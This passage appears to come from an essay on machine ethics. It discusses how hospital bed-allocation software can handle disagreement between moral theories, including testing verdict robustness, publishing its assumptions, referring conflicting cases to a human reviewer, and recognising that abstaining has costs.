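A designer can often make progress by testing whether the disagreement between methods changes the verdict. In the hospital case, the verdict changes at three years per point. If every method she takes seriously gives a rate between 0.5 and 2, Maria gets the bed and the designer doesn't need to know which method is best. If the rates run from 1 to 5, the methods conflict. Since the theories favour different patients, no verdict holds at every conceivable rate, so she has to defend the limits of her range. This is still easier than defending a single number.

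The designer can also publish what she assumed, including the theories, their credences, the method and any representative actions. She should state the exchange rate in terms that people can dispute. A nurse may have no opinion about variance normalization, but she can object to software that treats a point of severity as worth two years of life. Baum and Slavkovik want a machine's decisions to be traceable to explicit moral justifications, open to challenge and responsive to new perspectives. Publishing the cases in which another reasonable method would have reversed the verdict would make such challenges easier. However, doctors who know how many points a patient needs to get a bed may be tempted to exaggerate how sick their patients are.

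When the methods conflict, the software can refer the decision to a person. How often they conflict depends on the decisions. If they conflicted in 5% of cases, software that made 1,000 decisions a day would refer 50 of them. A hospital might find staff to review that many, but referral would take too long when a self-driving car is about to crash.

Abstaining also has moral consequences. If the software declines to choose and nobody else does, the bed stays empty and both patients go untreated. Baum and Slavkovik therefore treat deferring to a human, or picking the least objectionable option, as morally significant steps that designers must plan for.

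The human reviewer needs a method too. If she follows the theory she finds most plausible, she is using My Favourite Theory, and which theory gets applied depends on who is on duty. The software can help by showing her that the disagreement is over whether a point of severity is worth more than three years of life. Unless it is, Maria should get the bed. The reviewer may still find that hard to judge, but she can give Leo's family her reasons, which they can contest.
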